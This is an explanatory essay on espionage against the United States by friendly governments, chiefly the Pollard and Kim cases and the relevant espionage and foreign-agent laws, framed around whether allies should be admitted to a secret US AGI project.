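# Espionage by friendly governments against the United States, and what it implies for sharing AGI secrets with allies

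## What counts as spying by a friendly government

Governments allied with the United States, or close to it, have at times obtained its secrets by espionage, and three cases are the most prominent in the public record. Jonathan Pollard, a civilian analyst for the US Navy, passed classified documents to Israel in 1984 and 1985. He pleaded guilty in 1986 and received a life sentence. Robert Kim, a Korean-born American at the Office of Naval Intelligence, passed dozens of classified documents to a South Korean naval attaché in 1996. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit espionage and received a nine-year sentence, according to the Defense Human Resources Activity's *Navy 1989*, a Pentagon compilation of spy cases. French intelligence targeted American companies' technology. GAO's *Economic Espionage*, 1992 testimony from Congress's audit office, listed France with Israel and the Soviet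 Union as states whose spying on American technology had saved them billions of dollars and years of research.

The US government may one day have to decide whether scientists and officials from allied countries should work inside a secret project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The spy cases are a poor guide to that decision, even though they are the obvious evidence against admitting allies. Pollard and Kim were American citizens vetted by their own government, and neither had gained access through an agreement between governments.

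### Friends, sharing and theft

A friendly government is either a treaty ally of the United States, such as France or South Korea, or a partner with close defence or intelligence ties to it, such as Israel or Taiwan. These ties have never ruled out spying. *When Allies Steal Secrets*, a 2004 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, cited an official count of more than 90 countries with an intelligence presence in the United States. It argued that friendly countries spy because national interests never overlap perfectly. Taiwan, for example, relies on American help against China and wants to know at what point that help would come.

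The United States also spies on its allies. Engelberg (1985), in *Allies Said to Spy Frequently on Each Other*, a New York Times report written just after Pollard's arrest, said that the United States monitored Britain's coded messages during the Suez crisis of 1956. The intelligence scholar Jeffrey Richelson told him that allies "can get you into more trouble than your enemies". Former intelligence officers found the Pollard affair unusual because of its method, which was to use a clandestine agent inside the American government.

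Much of what allies learn reaches them lawfully, because American officials share intelligence and weapon designs with them under agreements. Handing over such material without authority to release it is a crime, as it was when Kim passed documents to the attaché. Allies may also pay Americans to argue their case before Congress and the press, as long as the people they hire register or qualify for an exemption.

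Open collection (gathering what anyone may read or observe) is lawful too, even for a hostile state. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), a federal appeals court threw out the espionage conviction of a man who had collected for Nazi Germany everything available on American aircraft production. It did so because the armed forces had never kept the material secret.

Spying is hardest to distinguish from lawful information gathering when it happens through conversation. GAO's *Economic Espionage* (1996), a statement to the Senate on five allies identified only by letter, reported that the intelligence service of "Country E" had considered "semi-overt" collection in 1991. The service planned to post more senior officers to Washington, probably to get more information from its contacts in government and business. Asking questions is not in itself a crime, but the contact may reveal something he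 has a duty to protect. The *Annual Report to Congress on Foreign Collection and Industrial Espionage* (1997) separated illegal from lawful methods. Its list of methods included unsolicited requests for information, misconduct during visits, and trade exhibitions, where the same ambiguity arises.

### How a friendly state obtains a secret

The easiest source for a foreign government to gain is a volunteer, someone who offers secrets without being approached. Pollard was one, and Michael Schwartz, a Navy lieutenant commander on a training mission in Riyadh, may have been another. The Navy charged that he gave Saudi officers intelligence digests and other classified papers between 1992 and 1994. The Defense Human Resources Activity found no sign that he took money, and according to one press account, he was trying to help a partner from the Gulf War.

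A state can also recruit, by finding an official with access and winning him over with money or an appeal to a shared homeland. Once the documents start to move, a volunteer and a recruit look much alike. Each has a handler, the foreign officer who tells the agent what to obtain and receives it. Among GAO's examples for "Country A" is an intelligence organisation for scientific collection that paid a US government employee for classified military documents. That closely matches the Pollard case, so nobody should count it as a second one. (GAO withheld the countries' names, and the list of names that circulates with the testimony is, by its own label, rumour.)

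Handlers need a reason to be in the country. A military attaché, an officer posted to an embassy, has an excellent one because meeting American officers is his job. Captain Baek Dong-Il, who received Kim's documents, was the South Korean embassy's naval attaché.

Spying by friendly governments also includes economic espionage, the secret taking of companies' technology or commercial plans for the benefit of a foreign government. In the late 1980s, according to GAO, the intelligence agency of "Country B" recruited agents in the European offices of three American computer and electronics firms. The agents were apparently stealing for a struggling Country B company that also owned an American firm doing classified work for the Pentagon. "Country D" had no foreign intelligence service. Its private companies gathered information for their own purposes, and its government obtained much of what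 they found, so an employee involved might never meet an intelligence officer.

Interception takes a secret in transit. American intelligence suspected a "Country A" company of covertly monitoring a Pentagon telecommunications system. Hacking takes the secret from the computer that holds it, and the thief need not enter the country or know anyone inside. GAO's 1996 examples include no break-in to a computer network, which probably reflects their date more than any restraint by allies. Hacking may matter most for an AI project, because its most valuable asset is a set of files.

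### Clearances, compartments and immunity

A security clearance is an official finding that a person may see classified information up to a given level, which in the American system means Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Investigators first look into the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. To see particular information at that level, the holder must also need it for his work. Officials put the most sensitive material in compartments, which are open only to people approved by name, whatever their clearance. The need-to-know rule is hard to enforce on a shared computer system. Kim's job was to run a program that tracked ships, yet he could call up highly classified reports from other agencies.

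Full clearances go only to American citizens. A foreign national usually joins a secret US programme after his own government vouches for him, and an agreement between the two governments sets what he may see. Officials can also mark a document "Noforn", which bars its release to foreign nationals, even those from friendly countries. Some of the material that Schwartz allegedly gave the Saudis had this marking.

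Diplomatic immunity protects accredited diplomats from prosecution in the country where they serve. The host can expel them, and their own government can waive the protection, though it rarely has a reason to. South Korea recalled Baek, who had immunity, and Kim went to prison. An allied official posted to an AGI project might have the same protection, depending on how the agreement classed him, but an allied engineer on an ordinary work visa would not.

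### What prosecutors have to prove

The main charges come from the Espionage Act of 1917, now part of the U.S. Code's *Espionage and Censorship* chapter. Section 793 covers gathering, passing on or losing information about the national defence, and carries a maximum of ten years in prison. To convict someone of gathering it, prosecutors must prove that he intended the information to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe it would.

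A cleared employee, who already holds the information lawfully, commits the offence by wilfully giving it to a person not entitled to receive it. *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023) notes that if he passes on knowledge rather than a document, prosecutors must also prove that he had reason to believe it could injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation. This extra requirement would apply if a researcher described a training method over dinner.

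Section 794 is the charge for classic spying. Prosecutors must show that the defendant delivered defence information to a foreign government or its agent, or tried to, with intent or reason to believe that it would be used to injure the United States or to benefit a foreign nation. The sentence can be up to life in prison. A court may impose death only if the offence led to the death of an American agent or directly concerned subjects such as nuclear weapons, war plans, cryptography and major elements of defence strategy.

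Neither section requires the information to be classified. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court read "national defense" to cover the armed forces and "related activities of national preparedness", and left juries to decide whether particular material fits. A government AGI project would very likely qualify. A private company's model might not if no agency was involved in it, and prosecutors would then have to rely on trade-secret law, chiefly the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. A separate law, section 783 of Title 50, provides a simpler charge against government employees. As Mulligan and Elsea describe it, the law makes it a crime for an official to give classified information without authority to anyone he has reason to suspect of acting for a foreign government.

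Other statutes cover people who pass no secrets. Section 951, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations* chapter, applies to anyone who agrees to operate in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control and does so without first notifying the Attorney General. It does not apply to diplomats or openly acknowledged foreign officials. The maximum sentence is again ten years. Appeals courts have not required proof that the defendant knew he had to notify anyone.

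The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) deals with influence. According to the text in the U.S. Department of Justice's *FARA Index and Act*, anyone who lobbies, handles publicity or raises money in the United States at a foreign government's order or request must register within ten days. Prosecutors must prove that a failure to register was wilful, and the maximum sentence is five years. They brought seven criminal cases from 1966 to 2015, after which enforcement increased, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)* (2023).

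### Whether it matters that the recipient is an ally

Sections 793 and 794 apply whether the foreign government is friendly or hostile, except for one wartime clause about passing military information to "the enemy". In *Gorin*, a Soviet agent had paid Hafis Salich, a civilian investigator for Naval Intelligence in California, for the contents of more than fifty reports, most of them about Japanese activity on the west coast. The defendants argued that such innocuous material could not show intent to harm the United States. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that advantage to any foreign nation was enough, and said "No distinction is made between friend or enemy." It added that a foreign government's status may change. The Court decided the case in January 1941, and by the end of that year the Soviet Union was receiving American military aid. The judges in *United States v. Heine* also read the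 statute as covering reports sent to "a friendly power" in peacetime. An official who only wants to help an ally can therefore still be guilty of espionage.

The foreign-agent laws are somewhat more lenient towards agents of friendly governments. Section 951 normally exempts a person engaged in a legal commercial transaction, but agents of Cuba, or of any country that the President designates as a threat, can lose that exemption. FARA exempts agents of a government whose defence the President deems vital to US defence, but only if the work serves the policies of both governments and the agent discloses in public statements whom he works for. Secret work for an allied intelligence service could hardly meet these conditions.

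Prosecutors also have discretion over whom to charge. In 2024 a grand jury indicted Sue Mi Terry, a former CIA analyst, under FARA for work that prosecutors tied to South Korean intelligence. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026), Terry argued that the government had unfairly singled her out over one of America's closest allies. The Justice Department answered that FARA applies to any undisclosed principal. According to The Korea Times' *US to drop S. Korea intelligence case against ex-CIA analyst* (2026), the department agreed in October 2026 to drop the case after 12 months if she observes limits on travel and contacts. She acknowledged taking gifts and assisting South Korean officers but admitted no wrongdoing. It is hard to tell whether South Korea's friendship with the United States helped her, because in 2025 the Attorney General had already told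 prosecutors to reserve criminal FARA and section 951 charges for conduct resembling traditional espionage.

The older cases also do not show consistent leniency towards people who passed secrets to friendly governments. Schwartz avoided a court-martial but lost his commission and pension, and Pollard was sentenced to life in prison.

### American insiders and allied insiders

An American insider is a US citizen with authorised access to secrets who passes them to another government, as Kim did. An allied insider is a national or official of a friendly state whom the United States authorises to access a secret programme. The term applies whether or not the person betrays anything, and most never do.

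The most notorious example is Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who came to the United States in 1943 with the British mission to the atomic bomb project. He worked at Los Alamos and gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. His case is evidence that failures in an ally's vetting can harm the United States, but not that allies steal American secrets, since he was deceiving the British government as well as the American one.

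The two positions differ in ways that affect what can be inferred from Pollard or Kim. An American insider has to hide his service to another state, while an allied insider serves one openly and may report home as part of his job. He commits no offence by sending his government information that the agreement entitles it to. The danger is that he will pass on more than the agreement allows, and a single conversation with a colleague in his own capital may be enough. But his hosts know from the first day which government he might favour and can plan his access accordingly, whereas nobody at the Office of Naval Intelligence had planned Kim's access around South Korea.

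### What an AGI project would have to protect

The most tangible secret is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model, given enough computing hardware. The weights are large files stored on guarded machines, so a thief needs either a way into the network or the help of someone with authorized access.

Algorithmic secrets are undisclosed methods for building better or cheaper models, and they are often short enough to remember and repeat. A project can keep a visiting scientist away from the weights and still get useful work from him. Keeping him away from the methods is much harder because he has come to work on them, and a search when he leaves will not find what he has memorized.

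The project's secrets also include its plans: its schedule and sites, the uses the government has in mind, and the terms on which it would share the results. Friendly services have long sought this kind of secret. Engelberg reported that a 1979 CIA study listed secret US policy or decisions concerning Israel among the most important targets of Israeli intelligence, along with scientific intelligence. Iranians captured the study in the American embassy in Tehran and published it.

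Knowledge of what the models can do is the easiest secret to overlook. The justices in *Gorin* saw that a foreign government could use the reports in that case to judge how well the United States caught spies, even though the reports contained no weapon designs. Similarly, an ally that learned an American model could break into its military networks would have good reason to rebuild them or start its own project, even without a copy of the weights.

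## Jonathan Pollard and Israel, 1984 to 1985

Jonathan Pollard spied for Israel from inside US naval intelligence for 17 months. The fullest public account is the CIA's *The Jonathan Jay Pollard Espionage Case* (1987), a damage assessment that a committee under the Director of Central Intelligence finished two years after his arrest. It relies heavily on Pollard himself, who talked to investigators at length after pleading guilty. Document receipts backed up part of his story, and polygraph sessions tended to confirm that he was cooperating in good faith. Even so, according to the assessment, he had probably distorted his importance to the Israelis. Almost everything known about what the Israelis said in private comes from Pollard, who had a habit of embellishing and was awaiting sentencing when he talked.

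### A clearance suspended and restored

Pollard was born in Texas in 1954 and grew up in Indiana, in a family that strongly supported Israel. By his own account, he had dreamed of emigrating there since he was 12. At Stanford University he told acquaintances that he worked for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. The CIA turned him down for a graduate fellowship because of his recent marijuana use, but the Navy hired him as an intelligence analyst in September 1979. His application claimed a master's degree he did not have. By December he had an interim Top Secret clearance and access to several compartments of restricted intelligence, before his background investigation was complete.

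In February 1980 Pollard volunteered for Task Force 168, the Navy's unit for collecting intelligence from human sources. He boasted of contacts in South Africa and falsely claimed that his father had been the CIA's station chief there. The unit assigned him to gather information from a South African defence attaché. Pollard went to meetings against orders and gave the attaché classified information without permission. In August 1980 the Navy suspended his Top Secret clearance and his access to compartmented information, but he could still see material classified up to Secret. A clinical psychologist described him as grandiose and manipulative, and saw a high risk that he would let information slip, but not a high risk that he would spy.

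Pollard responded with a formal grievance. In early 1981 a psychiatrist approved by the Navy recommended treatment but judged him fit for his job and no security risk. Pollard never sought the treatment. The officer responsible for the Navy's most sensitive material twice opposed restoring his access. The head of the Naval Intelligence Command restored it anyway in January 1982, and the Director of Naval Intelligence ordered close monitoring and quarterly reports. The reports stopped after October. When Pollard moved to a new post in 1984, his managers received a personnel file that left out Task Force 168 and the grievance, an omission that became one of the case's main security lessons.

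### The offer to Colonel Sella

Pollard gave investigators two reasons for spying. He said that at a 1982 conference where American and Israeli officials exchanged intelligence, the US delegation withheld material that its own rules allowed it to release. He also said the American response to the October 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut was so weak that he thought Washington might fail Israel in an emergency too. He said he decided to spy that autumn, but the CIA assessors believed he had been considering it since at least 1980 or 1981.

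Money was also a motive. In the spring of 1984 Pollard and his girlfriend, Anne Henderson, asked a friend to act as a go-between, telling the friend how much better they could all live on the proceeds. The friend refused. By July Pollard was behind on a credit-union loan of more than $4,000.

In late June 1984 an old friend of Pollard's family, active in pro-Israel causes, called to tell him that an Israeli officer wanted to meet him. The officer was Colonel Aviem Sella, a celebrated fighter pilot on leave from the air force to study for a doctorate at New York University. They met in a bar at the Washington Hilton, and Pollard immediately offered to supply American intelligence. He is usually classed as a volunteer because he had spent months looking for a way to spy, but the Israeli side made the first approach. The assessors suspected that the family friend had already passed on word of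 Pollard's frustration.

Sella told Pollard that Israel would not ask about American military capabilities. He wanted documents on Saudi Arabia and Soviet air defences, and photographs of the Iraqi nuclear reactor that Israel had bombed in 1981. He assigned a Hebrew letter to each of several payphones near Pollard's home. To arrange a meeting, he would call Pollard, mention a letter, and then call the matching payphone. At their second meeting, Pollard opened a briefcase containing a three-volume study of Saudi forces and satellite pictures of the reactor, and Sella said this was much better than anything Israel had. At the third, Israelis copied the papers at the Maryland house of Ilan Ravid, the Israeli embassy's scientific attaché.

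### Paris, November 1984

Rafael Eitan, the man in charge, was waiting in Paris. He was a veteran intelligence officer who had advised Israel's prime minister on counterterrorism, and he headed LAKAM, the Scientific Liaison Bureau, a small unit that collected scientific and technical intelligence. LAKAM was so obscure that the CIA's 1979 study of Israel's secret services did not mention it, as *The Jonathan Pollard Spy Case* (Richelson, 2012) points out. Eitan brought Joseph Yagur, the scientific counsellor at Israel's consulate in New York, who replaced Sella as Pollard's handler.

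Over three days the Israelis turned Pollard from an eager amateur into a paid agent. Eitan briefed him in alarming terms on how quickly Syria could overrun Israel, and said the country faced a technological Pearl Harbor. The Israelis swore him in as a citizen in a small ceremony. They gave him at least $10,000 in cash and set his pay at $1,500 a month, roughly what he took home from the Navy. They also bought a diamond and sapphire ring for Henderson, now his fiancée, and invented a rich "Uncle Joe Fisher" to explain both the ring and the trip.

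They spent little time discussing what would happen if Pollard were caught. Eitan told him to resign from the Navy rather than take a polygraph test. He assured Pollard that the American authorities would be unlikely to act against him, and that Israel could contain any action they did take.

### Deliveries, January to November 1985

By then Pollard worked full-time at the Navy's Anti-Terrorist Alert Center, where he covered terrorism and drug trafficking in North America and the eastern Caribbean. The Center gave him a courier card so he could carry classified papers to other agencies. The card let him take them out of any Defense Department building without being questioned.

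On 22 January 1985 Pollard spent four or five hours carrying documents to his car, enough to fill five suitcases. He told the guard that they were for a project in another building, and the guard let him leave the door open to save trouble. The next day, officially on sick leave, he delivered everything to the Washington flat of Irit Erb, a secretary at the Israeli embassy. Yagur was amazed at the volume.

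Pollard then brought documents to Erb's flat every second Friday, and he usually collected the originals that weekend, after the Israelis had copied them. On the last Saturday of each month he met Yagur for several hours to hear what had been useful and what Israel wanted next. Eventually the Israelis took a second flat in the same building and furnished it only with copying equipment. They raised his pay to $2,500 a month in February.

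That summer Pollard flew to Tel Aviv, where Eitan was in hospital recovering from eye surgery. Eitan went through a computerised list of the deliveries and told Pollard they had far exceeded expectations. He wanted the deliveries to go on for ten years. Israel would pay $30,000 a year into a Swiss account in the name of Danny Cohen, which would be Pollard's identity when he emigrated. Pollard said the plan horrified him, because he was afraid of being caught and hoped to stop soon. When he told Eitan so at a short second meeting, Eitan grew angry and insisted he had nothing to worry about.

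Eitan also repeated the assurance he had given in Paris that Washington would take no drastic action, this time citing past experience of similar situations. Pollard either did not say or did not know which situations Eitan meant. If the report is accurate, the head of the operation expected no serious consequences for Israel if it were caught. Pollard went home with about $12,000 for expenses. Yagur opened the Swiss account, but nobody had paid anything into it by the time of the arrest. The payments on record come to roughly $50,000, not counting the ring.

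Pollard's supervisor noticed in the autumn that Pollard was handling a lot of material on the Middle East, which had nothing to do with his job. On 25 October a co-worker reported that he seemed to be taking classified papers out of the building. The Naval Investigative Service opened an inquiry and called in the FBI, and on 18 November agents stopped Pollard on his way out with documents he had no authority to remove. He told them first that he was taking the papers to another agency, and then that they were for a journalist who supported the Afghan guerrillas. During three days of questioning he warned Yagur by telephone, and Yagur, Sella and Erb left the country.

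On 21 November Pollard and Henderson, whom he had married in August, drove to the Israeli embassy to ask for asylum. A security officer turned them away, and the FBI arrested them outside. Eitan, who had promised that Israel would take care of Pollard, said in 2014 that he had given the order to refuse them.

### What Israel asked for and what Pollard took

In Paris, according to Pollard, Yagur ranked Israel's requests. Nuclear intelligence on the Arab states and Pakistan came first, followed by the Arab states' "exotic" weapons, including chemical and biological ones. Soviet air defences were third and Soviet aircraft and their missiles fourth, though the assessment's summary puts aircraft above air defences. The organisation, deployment and readiness of Arab forces came last. The list included Soviet weapons because Moscow armed Israel's neighbours and might soon supply its newest equipment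 to Syria.

At the monthly sessions, Yagur made narrower requests. Many were about Syria: its drones, its command centre in Damascus, its units with Soviet advisers, and the health of President Hafez al-Assad. Yagur gave high priority to the Condor missile, which Egypt was developing with Argentina, and said the American reports Pollard supplied had filled an important gap.

In June or July 1985, Yagur asked Pollard for everything available on the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) headquarters outside Tunis and on the air defences of Tunisia and Libya. Israeli aircraft bombed the headquarters on 1 October. Pollard said that Yagur later passed on thanks from the highest levels of the Israeli government and told him the raid's planners had used his material.

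CIA assessors believed that Pollard's own choices influenced what Israel received more than its requests did. He took what he could reach and what interested him. On his own initiative, he supplied three daily intelligence summaries covering the Middle East, the Mediterranean and the Indian Ocean. Yagur came to depend on them so much that he once scolded Pollard for missing a day. Investigators estimated that the summaries amounted to about 1,500 messages, and they identified more than 800 other documents. Richelson described these documents as covering Iraqi and Syrian chemical weapons, the Soviet MiG-29 fighter, Pakistan's nuclear programme and an American assessment of Israel's forces.

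The true total may be higher than eight hundred publications. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told the sentencing court that the documents would fill a space of six by six by ten feet. Eight hundred publications would fill that space only if each made a stack about eight inches high. Either the estimate was loose, or investigators never identified much of what Pollard handed over. A Pentagon lawyer referred in a covering note to "many thousands" of publications.

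Pollard selected most of the material himself, so Israel's list of requests, even if he remembered it perfectly, would have been a poor guide to what it received. This matters for any secret project that admits people with loyalties elsewhere.

### Whether Israel sought American secrets

The CIA assessors wrote, under the heading "What the Israelis Did Not Ask For", that Israel never showed interest in US military activities, plans, capabilities or equipment. Pollard's supporters have relied on this passage since its release in 2012. The assessors attributed the claim to Pollard, but it is consistent with what Sella told him at their first meeting and with the subjects of the documents that investigators identified.

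It is also narrower than it sounds, because a state can seek American secrets without asking about American weapons. In Paris, Eitan asked Pollard for any information on US intelligence operations aimed at Israel. He wanted the names of the "rats", apparently meaning Israelis who informed for the United States. He also wanted CIA psychological studies or other "dirt" on senior Israeli politicians. A list of informants is among the most sensitive things an intelligence service holds. Such informants were a realistic concern, as Israel later jailed one of its own military intelligence officers, Yosef Amit, for spying for the United States.

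Pollard said that Yagur, standing behind Eitan, shook his head violently at these requests and later told him in private that obtaining such material would end the operation at once. According to Richelson's summary, the lawyers who prepared Pollard's sentencing papers said he refused some of Eitan's requests because he suspected a plan for political blackmail. The two accounts are compatible, and nothing in the released text indicates that Pollard delivered any of this material. But because the requests came from Eitan, the head of the unit, the restraint, if it was real, depended on the judgement of Yagur, his subordinate.

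Two of Yagur's own requests also concerned American secrets. He asked whether Pollard could join a committee, chaired by the State Department, that coordinated arms sales to the Middle East. This would have let Israel see American policy as officials made it. He also pressed, as Eitan had in Paris, for the Radio Signal Notation manual of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. Israel had tapped communications of the Soviet military mission in Damascus and hoped the manual would help decipher them. Pollard handed over the manual, which was a guide to American methods even though Israel wanted it for a Soviet target.

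During these years Yagur was also receiving documents on US weapons from Ben-Ami Kadish, an Army engineer, which counts against any general claim that Israel left American military technology alone. The finding therefore holds only for Pollard, and only for military secrets. It might reassure someone who feared that Israel was preparing to fight the United States, but it would do little to reassure an official guarding intelligence sources or the government's private deliberations.

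### How much harm he did

Weinberger set out the government's case in a 46-page statement to the judge, the *Weinberger Declaration* (1987). The Pentagon's general counsel had urged him to sign it in full, warning that a shorter version might lead the judge to assume that disclosures to an ally had "really done little to harm the United States". The declaration was therefore written to influence Pollard's sentence, which is a reason to read it with caution.

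Weinberger argued that secrets given to a friend can do as much damage as secrets given to an enemy. He wrote that once documents leave American control, nobody can enforce their protection, and the recipient has no incentive to protect them well. The recipient will probably use them for purposes the United States never intended. The documents also reveal how much Washington does and does not know.

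Weinberger's most concrete point was that most American agreements to share intelligence are trades, and an ally that already has the documents need not give anything in return for them. He added that Pollard had harmed foreign policy, had compromised sources and methods, and might have endangered American forces. As far as Weinberger knew, officials had not cleared any of the publications for release to Israel in unedited form.

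On 3 March 1987, the day before sentencing, he went much further in the *Supplemental Declaration of Caspar W. Weinberger, Secretary of Defense*. He found it difficult to conceive of "a greater harm to national security", and wrote of "the magnitude of the treason committed". Pollard's crime was not legally treason, because the US Constitution limits treason to making war on the United States or helping its enemies, and Israel was not an enemy.

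In *Defendant Jonathan J. Pollard's Second Memorandum in Aid of Sentencing*, Pollard's lawyers had complained that Weinberger's first statement was full of harms that "may have" or "could have" happened. In the fifteen months since the arrest, investigators had questioned Pollard at length and reviewed the documents, so the lawyers argued that the government should by now be able to point to any real damage. Weinberger nowhere alleged that the United States had lost an agent, moved equipment or changed its signals. The lawyers contrasted this with the case of Samuel Morison, a naval analyst who taught the Soviet Union something about American cameras by giving a magazine one satellite photograph. They said the volume of secrets was irrelevant compared with who received them. They also argued that Pollard's material had helped the Tunis raid without causing it, and noted that President Reagan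 had publicly defended Israel's right to strike at terrorists.

The defence lawyers' point that the declaration reported no actual losses carries weight, because they had clearance to read it, including the pages still withheld from the public. Prosecutors called the defence's picture of the harm distorted. Fifteen months is also a short time in which to discover that a source has been compromised, since a service that learns how it is being watched has good reason to keep quiet. For example, Richelson noted that Israel was itself a target of American collection, and that the documents could have helped its counterintelligence officers to defeat it. The lawyers said the only Soviet danger the declaration raised was that of a mole in Israeli intelligence, and later claims that the material reached Moscow remain unproven.

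The CIA assessors described two political harms in passages that are now public. Pollard had helped Israel plan the Tunis raid, and the affair led some friendly Arab governments to question whether American policy was even-handed. Pollard's main justification was that he had wanted Israel to win the next war, but the assessors believed Israel would win it easily without his help.

Most of the rest is still secret. In 2006 the CIA refused to release nearly all of its assessment. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, appealed, and in 2012 an interagency panel released scores of pages about Pollard's career and Israel's requests. It withheld most of pages 47 to 86, which cover what Israel gained and what the United States lost. One conclusion begins by not discounting the potential for serious long-term damage, but the rest of the sentence is missing. The wording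 suggests something milder followed.

Much of Weinberger's statement is also still withheld. An earlier public copy, the *Declaration of the Secretary of Defense*, lacked about 32 of its 46 pages, and the 2012 release restored little of substance. Weinberger later called the affair "comparatively minor", which is hard to reconcile with what he told the judge. The public evidence supports a large breach of trust and some diplomatic harm, but it does not settle whether the United States lost any particular source because of Pollard.

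### The "rogue operation" claim

After the arrest, Israel maintained that Pollard had worked for an unauthorised operation, and it disbanded LAKAM in 1986. If a few officers had acted without their government's knowledge, the affair would be weak evidence about whether an ally's leaders can be trusted to keep an agreement.

The CIA account makes it hard to believe that the operation was private. A serving air force colonel and a consular official worked on it, and the Israelis copied documents in the homes of two embassy employees. According to the study's terms of reference, the material went to Israel's Directorate of Military Intelligence, and the air force apparently used it to plan the Tunis raid. The thanks from the "highest levels" also suggest official backing, but that detail comes from Pollard, who had an interest in showing that Israel stood behind him.

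How much ministers knew is less certain. They could have read excellent reports on Syria without being told that the source was an analyst in the US Navy. The official Israeli investigation, which the assessors called "legally toothless", found no cabinet member complicit but criticised the prime and defence ministers for failing to discover and stop the operation. Ram Ben Barak, a former deputy head of Mossad, has said that the intelligence leadership neither knew of the recruitment nor authorised it. That could be true of Mossad, because LAKAM was a separate body. When an interviewer asked Eitan in 2014 whether Israeli officials had known, he answered "Of course", though he may have been spreading the blame.

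Israel did not treat the participants as rogues. Sella took command of Tel Nof, one of Israel's main air bases, around the time an American grand jury indicted him in February 1987. He gave up the post only under American pressure, and he kept his rank. Israel had agreed to help American investigators in return for immunity for those involved, but it did not tell the investigators about Sella and returned only part of the stolen material.

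In 1998 the Israeli government acknowledged that Pollard had been its agent and had worked for LAKAM. Richelson noted that it was trying to win his release, so the timing was tactical. Even so, the government gave up a denial it had defended for more than a decade. Bruce Riedel, a CIA analyst who reviewed an Israeli author's book on the case, thought the book's most important contribution was to refute the "rogue" story. Most likely, Pollard worked for the Israeli state through one of its regular agencies, and ministers either knew or took care not to ask.

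### The plea and the life sentence

Pollard pleaded guilty on 5 June 1986 to one count of conspiracy to deliver national defense information to a foreign government, under section 794. In return for his cooperation, prosecutors agreed not to ask for a life sentence. His wife, Anne, pleaded guilty to lesser charges. The agreement did not bind Judge Aubrey Robinson, who on 4 March 1987 sentenced Pollard to life in prison and Anne to five years.

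Prosecutors technically kept their promise by asking only for a substantial term, but Pollard argued that they had violated its spirit. In a statement published by Jewish Law, he said that the government had in effect asked for life, and that his lawyer had failed to object. He also faulted the lawyer for not seeking a delay when Weinberger's second declaration arrived the day before the hearing. The complaint about the government has some force, because Weinberger, a cabinet secretary, wrote of treason and said he could hardly imagine greater harm, which amounted to asking for a severe sentence. A federal appeals court ruled two to one against Pollard in 1992, largely because his lawyers had not appealed in time. The dissenting judge, Stephen Williams, called the government's conduct a fundamental miscarriage of justice.

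Pollard had damaged his own case by talking to the press. In November 1986 he gave a prison interview to Wolf Blitzer, then a correspondent for The Jerusalem Post, and described some of what he had handed over. The US government said Blitzer's article of 15 February 1987 disclosed classified information and violated a court order. Weinberger used the article to argue that Pollard would keep revealing secrets for as long as he was free to.

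Pollard's supporters have doubted that the interview was unauthorised. In *CIA Assessment Sheds New Light on Pollard's Sentencing, Intelligence Gathering*, Kamaras reported that Rabbi Pesach Lerner, who could not even bring a pen when he visited Pollard, was surprised that a journalist with cameras and tape recorders could have gone unnoticed. This doesn't address the CIA assessors' complaint that Pollard had failed to get the Justice Department's approval for the text, since the prison could have admitted Blitzer without that approval. The assessors thought the gravity of the crime had probably influenced the judge most, and the broken agreement less.

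Supporters also say that nobody else in American history has received a life sentence for passing secrets to an ally. Robert Kim received nine years, although he passed far fewer documents.

### Clemency, parole and later years

For two decades, Israeli leaders asked for Pollard's release. In a 1994 letter, President Clinton told a rabbi that he had considered the argument that Pollard spied for a friendly nation and had decided against clemency. Law enforcement and national security agencies had unanimously opposed it. In 1998 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu raised Pollard's release during peace talks, and the CIA's director, George Tenet, by his own account, threatened to resign if Pollard went free. James Woolsey, who had advised against clemency when he ran the CIA, supported it by 2012, partly because most of the Soviet and Chinese spies convicted in recent decades had received sentences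 shorter than the time Pollard had already served.

Pollard was paroled on 20 November 2015, thirty years after his arrest. He had to wear an electronic monitor, keep a curfew and stay in the United States until November 2020, and he moved to Israel the following month. On 20 January 2021, the last day of his first term, President Trump pardoned Sella, who had never stood trial. The White House said Israel had requested the pardon and had apologised. No Israeli went to prison over the affair, but Eitan's assurance had proved badly wrong for Pollard, who relied on it.

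The case still causes friction. In July 2025 Mike Huckabee, the US ambassador to Israel, met Pollard at the American embassy in Jerusalem. Ynetnews' *CIA, White House surprised by secret meeting*, drawing on The New York Times, reported that the meeting was not on Huckabee's official schedule and broke with long-standing diplomatic practice. Pollard called the meeting friendly. A White House spokeswoman said nobody there had known about it in advance, according to The New Arab's *White House was unaware US ambassador to Israel met with convicted spy* (2025). Several of Trump's prominent supporters were furious. One of them, a former naval intelligence officer, said "You can't sit down with traitors", according to Axios' *Huckabee visit with spy fuels MAGA's Israel divide* (2025).

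In August 2026 Pollard announced that he would run for the Knesset, Israel's parliament, as Benson (2026) reported in *Convicted spy and former US intelligence analyst Jonathan Pollard announces Knesset run*. He joined Israel First, a new party led by Sharren Haskel, a former deputy foreign minister. The party won no seats in the October election. It had 857 votes, or 0.02 per cent, after all the regular votes were counted, according to Goldberg (2026) in *From deputy minister to being outvoted by 'joke' candidate*.

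## Robert Kim and South Korea, 1996

On the evening of 24 September 1996, investigators arrested Robert Kim at Fort Myer, an Army post in Virginia, during a reception for South Korea's Armed Forces Day. He was standing beside Captain Baek Dong-Il, the naval attaché who had been receiving his documents. Like Pollard, Kim said he had only wanted to help a friendly country. But Kim's spying was on a much smaller scale, and the FBI watched more than half of it as it happened.

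### The meeting with Baek

Kim was born in Seoul, moved to the United States in 1966 and became a citizen in 1974. He joined the Navy as a civilian in 1978 and eventually held a Top Secret clearance. By 1995 he was a technical support engineer at the Office of Naval Intelligence in Suitland, Maryland, according to *Treasonous Tides* (Ruder, 2025), a veteran counterintelligence analyst's history of spying against the US Navy. Kim was in his mid-fifties and thinking about what to do after he retired.

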